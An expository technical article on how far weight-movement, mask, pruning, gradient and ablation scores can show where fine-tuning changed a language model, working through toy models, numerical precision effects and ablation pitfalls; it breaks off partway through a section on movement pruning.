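# How far mask, pruning, gradient and ablation scores can be trusted to show where fine-tuning changed a model

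## What does it mean to say where fine-tuning changed a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by calculating with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on a broad mass of text, then fine-tune it on narrower material to teach it to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so researchers ask which weights, or which larger parts of the model, hold what the model learned from it. They answer with localization scores, which give each part of the model a number meant to measure how much some behaviour depends on that part.

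The literature uses "where" to mean at least four different things. Whether a high score for one part of a model shows that the behaviour is located there depends on which meaning is intended.

### The parts of a model and how training changes them

Language models are neural networks. Such a network passes its input through successive layers of small processing units called neurons, and a weight is the strength of one connection between them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two halves. One half contains attention heads, which work in parallel; each head copies information to the current word from other relevant words in the text. (Strictly, these are tokens, which may be fragments of words.) The other half, the feed-forward network or MLP, contains the neurons and processes each word separately. Every head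 and every feed-forward block adds its result to a running total that passes up through the layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as the model's central highway. The same information can therefore often reach the output by more than one route, which causes problems discussed below.

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly, and each training step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In pretraining, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. Post-training covers all the fine-tuning that turns the pretrained model into a released one. It includes supervised learning from example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards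 desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones.

Localization research applies masks, pruning, ablation and grafting to the finished weights. A region is the set of weights, neurons, heads or layers that a score selects. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts to keep and which to switch off or reset to their pretrained values. Pruning sets weights or neurons to zero, originally to make models smaller. Ablation removes a part, or replaces its output with zeros or an average, to see how this affects the model's behaviour. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of one region into the pretrained model and leaves the rest of that model unchanged.

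### Four questions and a toy model

Given a model before and after fine-tuning, someone who asks where the change is might want to know any of these:

- Which weights moved?
- Which changed weights suffice to give the pretrained model the new behaviour?
- Which changes does the behaviour need?
- Which parts does the fine-tuned model use to produce the behaviour, whether or not they changed?

A model with three weights, p, u and v, is enough to pull the answers apart. Its output is

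y = p × min(1, u + v)

and we can say that the model shows the new behaviour when y = 1 and lacks it when y = 0.

| State of the model | p | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretrained, with u alone copied over | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with u alone reverted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with p set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

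Fine-tuning changed only the weights u and v. Copying over either one alone is enough to create the behaviour. Reverting u alone doesn't remove it, because v still brings the sum up to 1, so the behaviour needs at least one of the two changes but neither one in particular. Setting p to zero removes the behaviour, even though fine-tuning didn't change p. A researcher could therefore correctly report "u and v", "u", "neither by itself" or "p", depending on whether they looked for the weights that changed, a change that is enough to create the behaviour, a change it can't do without, or a weight it depends on.

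The general version takes one line. Write θ_pre for the pretrained weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones and γ for a mask with a one wherever a weight belongs to the region. The grafted model, as Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, define it, is

θ(γ) = γ × θ_ft + (1 − γ) × θ_pre

weight by weight. The region is sufficient if θ(γ) performs about as well as θ_ft. It is necessary if θ(1 − γ), the fine-tuned model with only that region put back, loses the behaviour. So a region is necessary exactly when everything outside it fails to be sufficient, and nothing stops a model from having several small sufficient regions and no small necessary one.

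The toy model behaves like an OR gate. If the formula were y = p × u × v, it would behave like an AND gate, so copying u alone would leave y unchanged, and reverting u alone would undo the whole change in y. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw the same contrast for experiments that copy a model's internal activity from one run into another. Restoring a part's activity in a failing run tests whether the part is sufficient for the behaviour. Corrupting it in a working run tests whether the part is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

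### The four questions in real models

Movement is the easiest thing to measure, since it only requires subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it for the attention weights of several open models and found the largest changes near the output. In a model with 13 billion weights, the last layer moved about twice as far as the early ones. But movement can also be small everywhere. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones. Afterwards the models were much less toxic, yet the output weights of every neuron pointed in almost the same direction as before (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical). All the weights had moved slightly, so a list of the ones that moved would be accurate but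 of little use.

Testing for sufficiency gives much smaller regions. Panigrahi and colleagues studied ordinary language skills, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. At such small sizes, grafting the weights that had moved most, or weights chosen at random, recovered far less. The result shows that a tiny sufficient region exists, but not that it is the only one. In the toy model, for example, a search that returned u would have given no information about v.

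*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of necessity with newly learned facts. It fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films, then used the fine-tuned weights at some words of a test sentence and the pretrained weights at the rest. The models had two routes to the right answer, one active while processing the first actor's name and the other at the last word before the answer. Using fine-tuned weights at both places nearly restored full performance, while using them everywhere except those two places gave almost nothing. For some models and some sentence patterns, a single route was enough, as u is in the toy model. But the routes were far from fully redundant, since in three of the four models, using pretrained weights only at the last word brought accuracy close to zero.

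Redundancy also distorts ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda point to backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. In one case the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked much less important than it was.

The remaining question is which parts the fine-tuned model uses, and people confuse it with the others more often than any other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which a model reads that the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q, then says what box F contains. In the pretrained Llama-7B, the paper identified 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model when the outputs of all other heads were replaced with averages. The same 72 heads recovered between 88% and 97% of the performance of three models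 fine-tuned from Llama-7B, while random sets of the same size scored essentially zero. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, yet a map of the heads in use looked largely the same as before. A new search in the arithmetic models did find more heads (175, roughly a superset of the original 72), but anyone who took the map to show what fine-tuning had added would have been badly wrong.

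In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed two models through fine-tuning and found that the attention components behind a task shifted a great deal, even for tasks the models already did well, while the feed-forward components shifted less. This is compatible with the findings of Prakash and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the original heads could still do the task in models trained on something else. Chen and colleagues trained on the task itself and measured how strongly each connection contributes. The original heads can remain adequate for a task even as their individual contributions change and other components contribute more.

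Two further results show how much the answer depends on the choice of intervention. Panigrahi and colleagues first reset the weights outside their region to their pretrained values, then tried setting them to zero instead. With zeroing and no retraining, no region worked, not even one that contained 90% of the weights. As with p, the small region holds the change, but the change is useless without the unchanged weights around it. A part that a model uses also doesn't necessarily help it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, zeroed the output of up to three attention heads in small instruction-tuned models and often improved their performance. One model's accuracy on arithmetic questions not used to choose the heads rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Nguyen and colleagues note that such an ablation measures the effect of the intervention and does not reveal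 what the removed heads compute.

### What a location is for

People want to know where fine-tuning changed a model for several reasons. Some want to explain what fine-tuning does. Others want to edit a model, for instance to correct a fact or remove a skill, and Zhang and colleagues treat localization as the diagnosis that comes before such an edit. Knowing the location might also let people monitor a model by watching a few neurons while it runs. Others want to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, which later fine-tuning can wear away. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that freezing the right weights would prevent this.

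These purposes call for different answers. Deleting the behaviour from the toy model requires either reverting both u and v or setting p to zero and accepting the damage to anything else that p does. Reverting u alone is not enough, although u was sufficient to create the behaviour. Protecting the behaviour is harder still, because it requires freezing all three weights. If only p and u are frozen, y = 1 while v is zero, but later training could push v to −1, which cancels u and brings y back to 0. A monitor that checks only u will fail to detect the same behaviour in a model that acquired it through v.

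### What a trustworthy score would have to do

Anyone who reports a score therefore has to state which question it is meant to answer and give evidence that it does. Four tests can provide this evidence.

The region with the highest scores should work better than a random region of the same size. If it doesn't, the scores have contributed nothing. A stricter test is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and see how much of the finding survives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this test, and takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects cases where methods for explaining neural networks gave plausible results on networks with random weights.

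A score should also recover a location that is already known. Nobody knows the location in an ordinary fine-tuned model, so *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) wrote new information into a small, chosen set of weights and tested whether localization methods could find them. This is the closest thing the field has to a test with known answers. However, ordinary fine-tuning can spread a change over the whole model, and a method that finds information confined to a few weights may do worse when the change is spread out.

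The result should also be stable. Li and colleagues argue that if a region is a real property of the model, different sets of examples of the same behaviour should lead to the same region. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the size of what all the regions share divided by the size of everything that any of them contains, so 1 is perfect agreement. A method can fail this test and still find a sufficient region every time. If it returned u from one set of examples and v from another, the IoU would be zero although both regions are sufficient, and the mistake would be to call either one the only location.

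Last, a score should predict what happens when someone copies, reverts, freezes or edits the region. Li and colleagues require that changing the region changes the behaviour and leaves unrelated abilities alone. The prediction can fail even when a method is supported by good causal evidence. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact in a language model by editing weights in a different place from the one where existing methods located it. The localization may well have correctly identified which parts the model uses to recall these facts, which were learned in pretraining, but it did not reliably predict where an edit would work.

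## Is it enough to look at which weights moved?

The simplest localization score is the size of the weight difference, which for a single weight is |θ_ft − θ_pre|. For a head or a layer, researchers can square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This score needs no calibration data, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate scores. The learned grafts in RoBERTa outperformed it, at least at very small graft sizes.

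The score would be most useful if fine-tuning left most weights unchanged, because there would then be only a few to investigate. In 2025, it began to look as though reinforcement learning does this.

### Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. They counted seven training algorithms as reinforcement learning, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and general preference training, so we can learn little from it about refusals or values in particular.

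Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. Training only the changed weights was still enough to match the original run's test performance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and updated only those weights, 94% of the final weights matched the original run, and the average test score was slightly higher (41.9 against 40.3). Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

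How many weights count as unchanged depends on the tolerance used to compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In their appendix, they repeat the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, and the unchanged share for one mathematics model falls from 81% to 52%. At that smaller tolerance, the share ranges from 50% to 88% across the twelve models they list.

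Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance is the wrong test, because a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still pass as unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored values before and after training were identical bit for bit. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 19%. Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights, but the original paper's headline figure of 5% to 30% changed is too low for many models.

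### Updates too small to store

Most of these models keep their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the values are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.00012. Rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than half that spacing, or about 0.00006.

Training steps in reinforcement learning are much smaller. Most runs use the Adam optimizer, which divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size. This ratio is seldom much above one, so a step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, whatever the gradient's size. A common learning rate is 0.000001. For a weight near 0.02, about 60 such steps in the same direction must accumulate before the stored value changes.

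The number of steps depends heavily on the size of the weight:

| Weight near | Gap between stored values | Steps of 0.000001 needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 490 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 60 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | about 8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000095 | 1 |

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, checked this account on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The median weight magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018, well inside the range where a single step is too small to change the stored value. At each training step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values did not change. So a weight that stays the same has usually still received a non-zero gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues had interpreted the unchanged weights in one of their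 runs as weights that training never updated.

Whether these small updates are lost permanently depends on the software. Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with far finer steps, and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Small updates then add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. If the only copy is in bfloat16, they can't add up, and a weight can receive small updates in the same direction throughout training without changing. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how an update can change nearly every weight in the float32 copy while about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same.

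Weight changes that disappear when a model is rounded to bfloat16 can still have a large effect on its behaviour. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave a model 64 logic puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. A single training step raised the float32 model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the rounded copy was still at 19% after three steps. A jump this large in one step may reflect something simple, such as learning the answer format, but it is still a change in behaviour. Anyone comparing the bfloat16 files would have found almost no difference, because the change was spread very thinly across the float32 weights.

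The float32 files would not have given a useful ranking either. Adam scales each weight's update by the ratio of its average gradient to that gradient's typical size. On the first step the two are equal in size, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and practically every weight that has a gradient moves the same distance. More than a billion weights therefore tie on the magnitude score.

Which file a researcher analyses also matters. Gao and Gao found that after longer training the saved float32 master could score 12 to 50 points below its rounded copy, because the rounded copy had produced the training data. A researcher who measured weight changes in one and tested the behaviour of the other would be studying two different models.

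### Is it all rounding?

Rounding explains only part of why weights appear unchanged. With a float32 master copy, small updates in the same direction eventually add up to a visible change. One model in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues had more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A weight near 0.02 that moved by 0.000001 per step in a constant direction would have moved by 0.003 in total, or about 25 stored values. Yet 38% of that model's weights ended at their starting values, so the updates to them must have been small or have largely cancelled out.

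Mukherjee and colleagues point mainly to the training data. Even supervised fine-tuning left about 91% of the weights unchanged when the model trained on correct answers it had written itself, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Training on text to which a model already assigns high probability pushes its weights less consistently in any direction. Miahi and Belilovsky stress the learning rate, which is typically lower in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Both explanations could be true, and comparing the public models can't separate them because those models differ in data, learning rate and length of training all at once.

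Learning rate and numerical precision strongly affect how sparse the weight changes appear. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in float32 largely removed it, with no gain in performance. A November 2026 paper, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, likewise reports that float32 updates can change every weight, and adds that training directly in bfloat16 needs a higher learning rate to offset the updates lost to rounding. A researcher can therefore turn a "small subnetwork" into a large one by changing a setting unrelated to what the model is learning.

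Separate runs change many of the same weights. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model, Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs on different data. For the query weights, which help decide what each attention head looks at, the average IoU between two runs was 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. Part of the reason is that small weights change more easily, as the table above shows, and the changed weights included more small ones than chance would predict. The runs all began from the same pretrained model, so they began with the same small weights. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the shared weights have anything to do with the task.

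Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting a model without changing what it computes. Inside an attention head, one matrix (the value matrix) produces a set of numbers and another (the output matrix) reads them. Multiplying both matrices by the same rotation R leaves the result as it was, because the two rotations cancel:

(V R)(O R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Oᵀ = V Oᵀ

They then trained the rewritten model and compared it with a normal run. The overlap between the two sets of changed weights fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers training. The result is also a problem for localization, because it shows that the list of changed weights depends partly on how a model encodes its function. Two models that compute exactly the same function, trained in the same way, give different lists.

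### Deleting most of the difference at random

Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the score has to rely on the size of each change. An older result casts doubt on whether any particular part of the weight difference is special. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) took models fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code, and randomly deleted most of the weight difference. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), resets each weight to its pretrained value with probability p and multiplies the surviving differences by 1/(1 − p). With p at 90%, the models performed about as well as before, as did a model with 70 billion weights at 99%.

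The reason is that a neuron adds up many small contributions. Suppose fine-tuning has changed 1,000 of a neuron's incoming weights and each change adds 0.001 to its input, for a total of 1. If we keep a random 100 of the changes and multiply them by ten, each adds 0.01 and the total is still about 1. More generally, if one weight's change contributes c, DARE sets that contribution to zero with probability p and otherwise scales it up to c/(1 − p). Its average is still c, and its variance is c² × p/(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.9 and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.095.

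This also explains when DARE fails. Without the rescaling, the total shrinks, and Yu and colleagues found that dropping 30% or 40% of the difference then noticeably damaged the model. The error also grows with the size of the changes. Supervised fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but in models with continued pretraining the differences reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working.

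Finding that 10% of the weight difference is enough to give a pretrained model its new skill doesn't show that the skill is located only in those weights. If we divide all the weights at random into ten equal groups, each group should be enough by itself with the rescaling. By the same reasoning, the skill would then be located in ten groups that have no weights in common, or in a hundred such groups at 99% deletion.

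One fair defence of localization is that DARE amplifies the changes it keeps, whereas a graft copies them unchanged, and a region that works without amplification is harder to find. The RoBERTa graft was also much smaller. It used 0.01% of the weights, compared with the 1% that DARE keeps at 99% deletion, and random grafts of the same size could not match it. A small sufficient region can therefore still be informative, but only if random regions of the same size fail when given the same amplification, or none if the region had none.

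Later work on training weights, rather than deleting them, shows that randomly chosen regions can perform well. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, froze a language model except for a random selection of attention weights. In a model with 13 billion weights, training 0.1% of them gave an average score of 75.8 on eleven language tasks, the same as training them all, and training 0.001% still gave 75.2. The smallest selections needed learning rates as high as 0.1, which would normally make training fail. Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a weak baseline, but almost any chosen region will look special when compared with a random control trained at an unsuitable learning rate.

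Training selected weights can still work better than training random ones. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, again used reinforcement learning on mathematics, but selected weights before training by how sensitive the model's own answers were to each one. Training the most sensitive 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and selections of every size clearly beat random ones. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, instead trained only the least sensitive weights. They used the resulting weight differences to add and remove classification skills, with better results than earlier methods. The models and tasks differ, so these results can't establish which selection rule is better. They do show that training very different sets of weights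 can add a new skill, and Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng note that a sufficient set "need not be unique".

### What the size of a change can establish

Comparing weights is most reliable for ruling out a layer as the site of a change. If every stored number in a layer is identical before and after fine-tuning, no change to that layer's weights caused the new behaviour. This holds only for the copy of the model that actually runs, as the logic puzzles showed. The behaviour may still use the unchanged layer, as it used p in the toy model.

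A small weight difference also limits how much a matrix's output can change for a given input. The change can't exceed the size of the weight difference times the size of the input. But this limit applies to one matrix at a time, and small changes in many matrices can add up to a large change in behaviour.

A large change in a model's weights does not prove that the change had any effect. For example, rotating a layer's value and output matrices together can alter almost every number in them, by amounts comparable to the numbers themselves, without changing the function the model computes. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a pure rotation, but the example shows that the size of a change is not enough evidence on its own.

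For small changes, the effect of fine-tuning on the loss is approximately a sum over weights:

change in loss ≈ Σ gᵢ × Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the distance that weight i moved, with its sign, and gᵢ is the gradient there. Suppose one weight moved by 0.001 where the gradient is 0.1, and another moved by only 0.00001 where the gradient is 50. The first contributes 0.0001 and the second 0.0005. A ranking by size puts the first weight a hundred times higher, although it had a fifth of the effect.

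## How do gradient, movement and ablation scores rank the parts of a model?

Most commonly used scores ignore the pretrained model, unlike the product of gradient and weight difference. Engineers developed these scores to find which weights they could delete to make a model smaller, and localization research adopted them largely unchanged. But deleting a weight sets it to zero, whereas undoing fine-tuning returns it to its pretrained value.

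### Estimating the cost of deleting a weight

The direct way to learn what a weight does is to delete it and measure the loss again. For a network with m weights this takes m + 1 runs over the data, which is hopeless when m is in the billions. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, found a cheap substitute. They give each weight a switch c, equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is deleted, so that the network uses c × w. Then they compute how fast the loss changes as the switch just begins to turn. This rate is the weight times its gradient, and the score is its absolute value:

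SNIP score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

One forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients give the score for every weight at once.

The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight goes from its present value to zero. This can be badly wrong for a large weight, especially where training has succeeded. Suppose the loss is (w − 2)²/2 and training has brought w to 2. The gradient there is zero, so the SNIP score is zero, yet deleting the weight raises the loss from 0 to 2. Lee and colleagues designed the score to prune untrained networks, but localization research applies it after training.

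A common adjustment is to take the absolute value for each example before averaging. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this version to look for weights behind refusals. If a weight's gradient is +0.2 on half the examples and −0.2 on the other half, the original formula gives zero and the adjusted one gives 0.2 × |w|. The adjusted score detects weights that matter on individual examples, but it also counts effects that cancel out over the dataset. Two papers can therefore report different quantities under the name "SNIP scores". In either version, a weight that harms the behaviour ranks as high as one that helps it by the same amount.

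Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, did without gradients altogether. Their score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signal it receives:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs to that weight over all the calibration text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of 100 contributes 10 to the sum it feeds, while a weight of 1 with an input of 1 contributes 1, so deleting the smaller weight would do more damage. Ranking weights by size alone is therefore risky in large language models, where a few internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured an average accuracy of 54.2% when they chose the weights with Wanda and 46.9% when they chose them by size alone, compared with 60.0% for the intact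 model.

Wanda needs only a forward pass over calibration data, which in the paper is 128 sequences of ordinary web text. A weight's score is exactly how much deleting that weight alone would change the output it feeds. The assumption is that a large change there means a large change in the model's behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the loss, so the calibration examples affect the score only through the activations they produce. A weight that receives strong activations from all English text will score highly whether the examples are about arithmetic or recipes.

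Sun and colleagues compare each weight's score only with those of the other weights that feed the same output, and delete the same share of weights from each group. This improved pruning of language models. But a region made of the top 1% of every group necessarily contains 1% of every layer, so it can't be evidence that one layer matters more than another.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is a way around the assumption of a constant rate. It starts from a baseline value, moves in a straight line to the actual value and averages the gradient along the way:

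score = (w − w_base) × (average gradient between w_base and w)

All the parts under study move together, so the scores add up to the total difference in output between the baseline and the actual model, which SNIP scores do not. Zhang and colleagues describe the method for any internal part of a language model, including neuron activity, and note that in practice researchers approximate the average with a fixed number of steps. Twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as SNIP.

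The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. In the toy model y = p × min(1, u + v), all three weights equal 1 after fine-tuning. With a baseline of zero for all three, p scores 0.75 and u and v score 0.125 each. With the pretrained values as the baseline, p scores 0 because fine-tuning didn't change it, and u and v score 0.5 each. Both sets of scores add up to 1, the full change in y, but the zero baseline divides up credit for everything the model does, while the pretrained baseline covers only what fine-tuning added.

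### Removing a part and measuring what happens

Ablation avoids these approximations by carrying out the removal. The score of part k is

ablation score = L(model with part k replaced) − L(intact model)

Ablation needs a separate run over the calibration data for each part it scores. This takes little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, but a modern model has far too many weights to ablate one at a time, so researchers mostly ablate heads, neurons or layers.

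Researchers who ablate part of a model also have to choose what to replace its output with. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of examples, and resample ablation uses its output on another randomly chosen example. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that any replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the current input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement gives later layers false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

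Setting a neuron's activity to 0 is often a poor way to remove the information it carries. Suppose the activity is 6 when the model reads a true statement and 2 when it reads a false one. A neutral value would be 4. Because 0 is below even the value for a false statement, the ablated model receives a stronger "false" signal than any real false statement produces. On false statements, the ablation strengthens the correct answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the general point that zero, mean and resample ablation each remove, reverse or exaggerate a signal by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and that nobody sets deliberately.

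To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, Li and Janson trained, for each part, the constant replacement that harms the model least. They tested GPT-2 small on a standard task in which Mary and John go to a shop, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. For the median part, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage these ablations measured therefore came from the replacement itself. The choice of replacement also changed how the parts ranked. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each part's output with its output on a matched sentence with different names. Mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.83 with this reference, and zero ablation 0.59.

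*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the parts needed for a task. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more parts to perform well. Some parts may seem necessary only because later layers depend on their average output, which is unrelated to the task.

### Redundant parts and parts that compensate

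Even with a perfect replacement for an ablated part, the part's score depends on what all the others do once it is gone. In the toy model, ablating u and v one at a time gives both a score of zero, because each compensates for the loss of the other.

Backup heads cause the same problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name on the test with Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, measured in logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

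Gong and colleagues also prove that scores of this kind cannot always identify backups. A perfectly dormant backup and a part that does nothing can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no formula that uses only these quantities, one part at a time, can distinguish them. Their method is to remove the main heads first and then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. They tested how well different rankings placed the eight known backups above the other heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60, the best gradient score on the intact model 0.67 and their method 0.94. However, their method requires knowing the main heads in advance. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40.

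*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures individual heads on the same test and finds that removing the main heads raised one backup head's measured effect from 0.05 to 0.31. The paper also documents the opposite pattern, in which two heads each have less effect without the other because one passes information to the other. If an effect requires both heads, removing either one eliminates it, so each head's score includes the whole effect. Adding single-part scores can therefore overstate a group's importance as easily as understate it. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), one group of heads supports the right name and another suppresses it. The sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of removing both groups by 1.83 logits.

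Later layers can compensate for an ablated layer without being spare copies of it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,209 factual prompts in a model with 7 billion weights. It compared each layer's direct effect, meaning what the layer adds to the predicted word's logit while everything else stays fixed, with its total effect, which lets later layers react. An ablation score measures the total effect. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the most likely word's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example,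 if a layer adds 10 to the logit and later layers normally take away 7 in response, deleting that layer lowers the logit by only 3.

McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts during training, still compensates when a part is removed, contrary to an earlier theory that dropout forces models to learn this. Rescaling explains part of the compensation. Transformers rescale the running total before reading from it, so when removing a contribution shrinks the total, rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this by measurement. The size of the effect varies, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it.

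Ahmad and colleagues explain the compensation by proposing that the parts responsible were active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true, weakened the neurons that carried the verdict by controlled amounts, and measured how neurons and other small components further up the model responded. Of the 81 components they could test, 68 responded in proportion to the amount of signal removed. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the verdict neurons, and did so less as the signal weakened. This compensation doesn't require any of them to detect a failure and switch on. Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, which goes further than their data, since 13 components didn't clearly fit and the main experiments cover one task. But it does account for compensation that there was no obvious reason for training to produce.

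A low ablation score accurately predicts that removing only that part will have little effect, but it is weak evidence that the part was unused.

### Movement pruning, step by step

Ablation and gradient scores are computed on a finished model, while movement pruning collects its score during fine-tuning. *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) introduced the method to compress BERT, an early transformer, for particular tasks. The usual method at the time deleted the smallest weights. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that the smallest ones before it are nearly always the smallest ones afterwards, so the task hardly affected which weights were deleted.

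Their procedure gives every weight w a second trainable number, its score S, and repeats four steps:

1. Keep the v% of weights with the highest scores and treat the others as zero.
2. Run the network on training examples with this mask and compute the loss.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent, and update the scores as well.
4. Lower v according to a schedule, until only the intended share of weights is left.

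Updating the scores takes a trick. A slight change in one score almost never alters which weights are in the top v%, so the true gradient of the loss with respect to a score is zero and the scores would never change. Sanh and colleagues use a straight-through gradient, which means that the backward pass treats the selection step as if it weren't there. The gradient for the score then works out as w × ∂L/∂w. After many steps, the score is a running sum:

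S = −α × Σ (w × ∂L/∂w)

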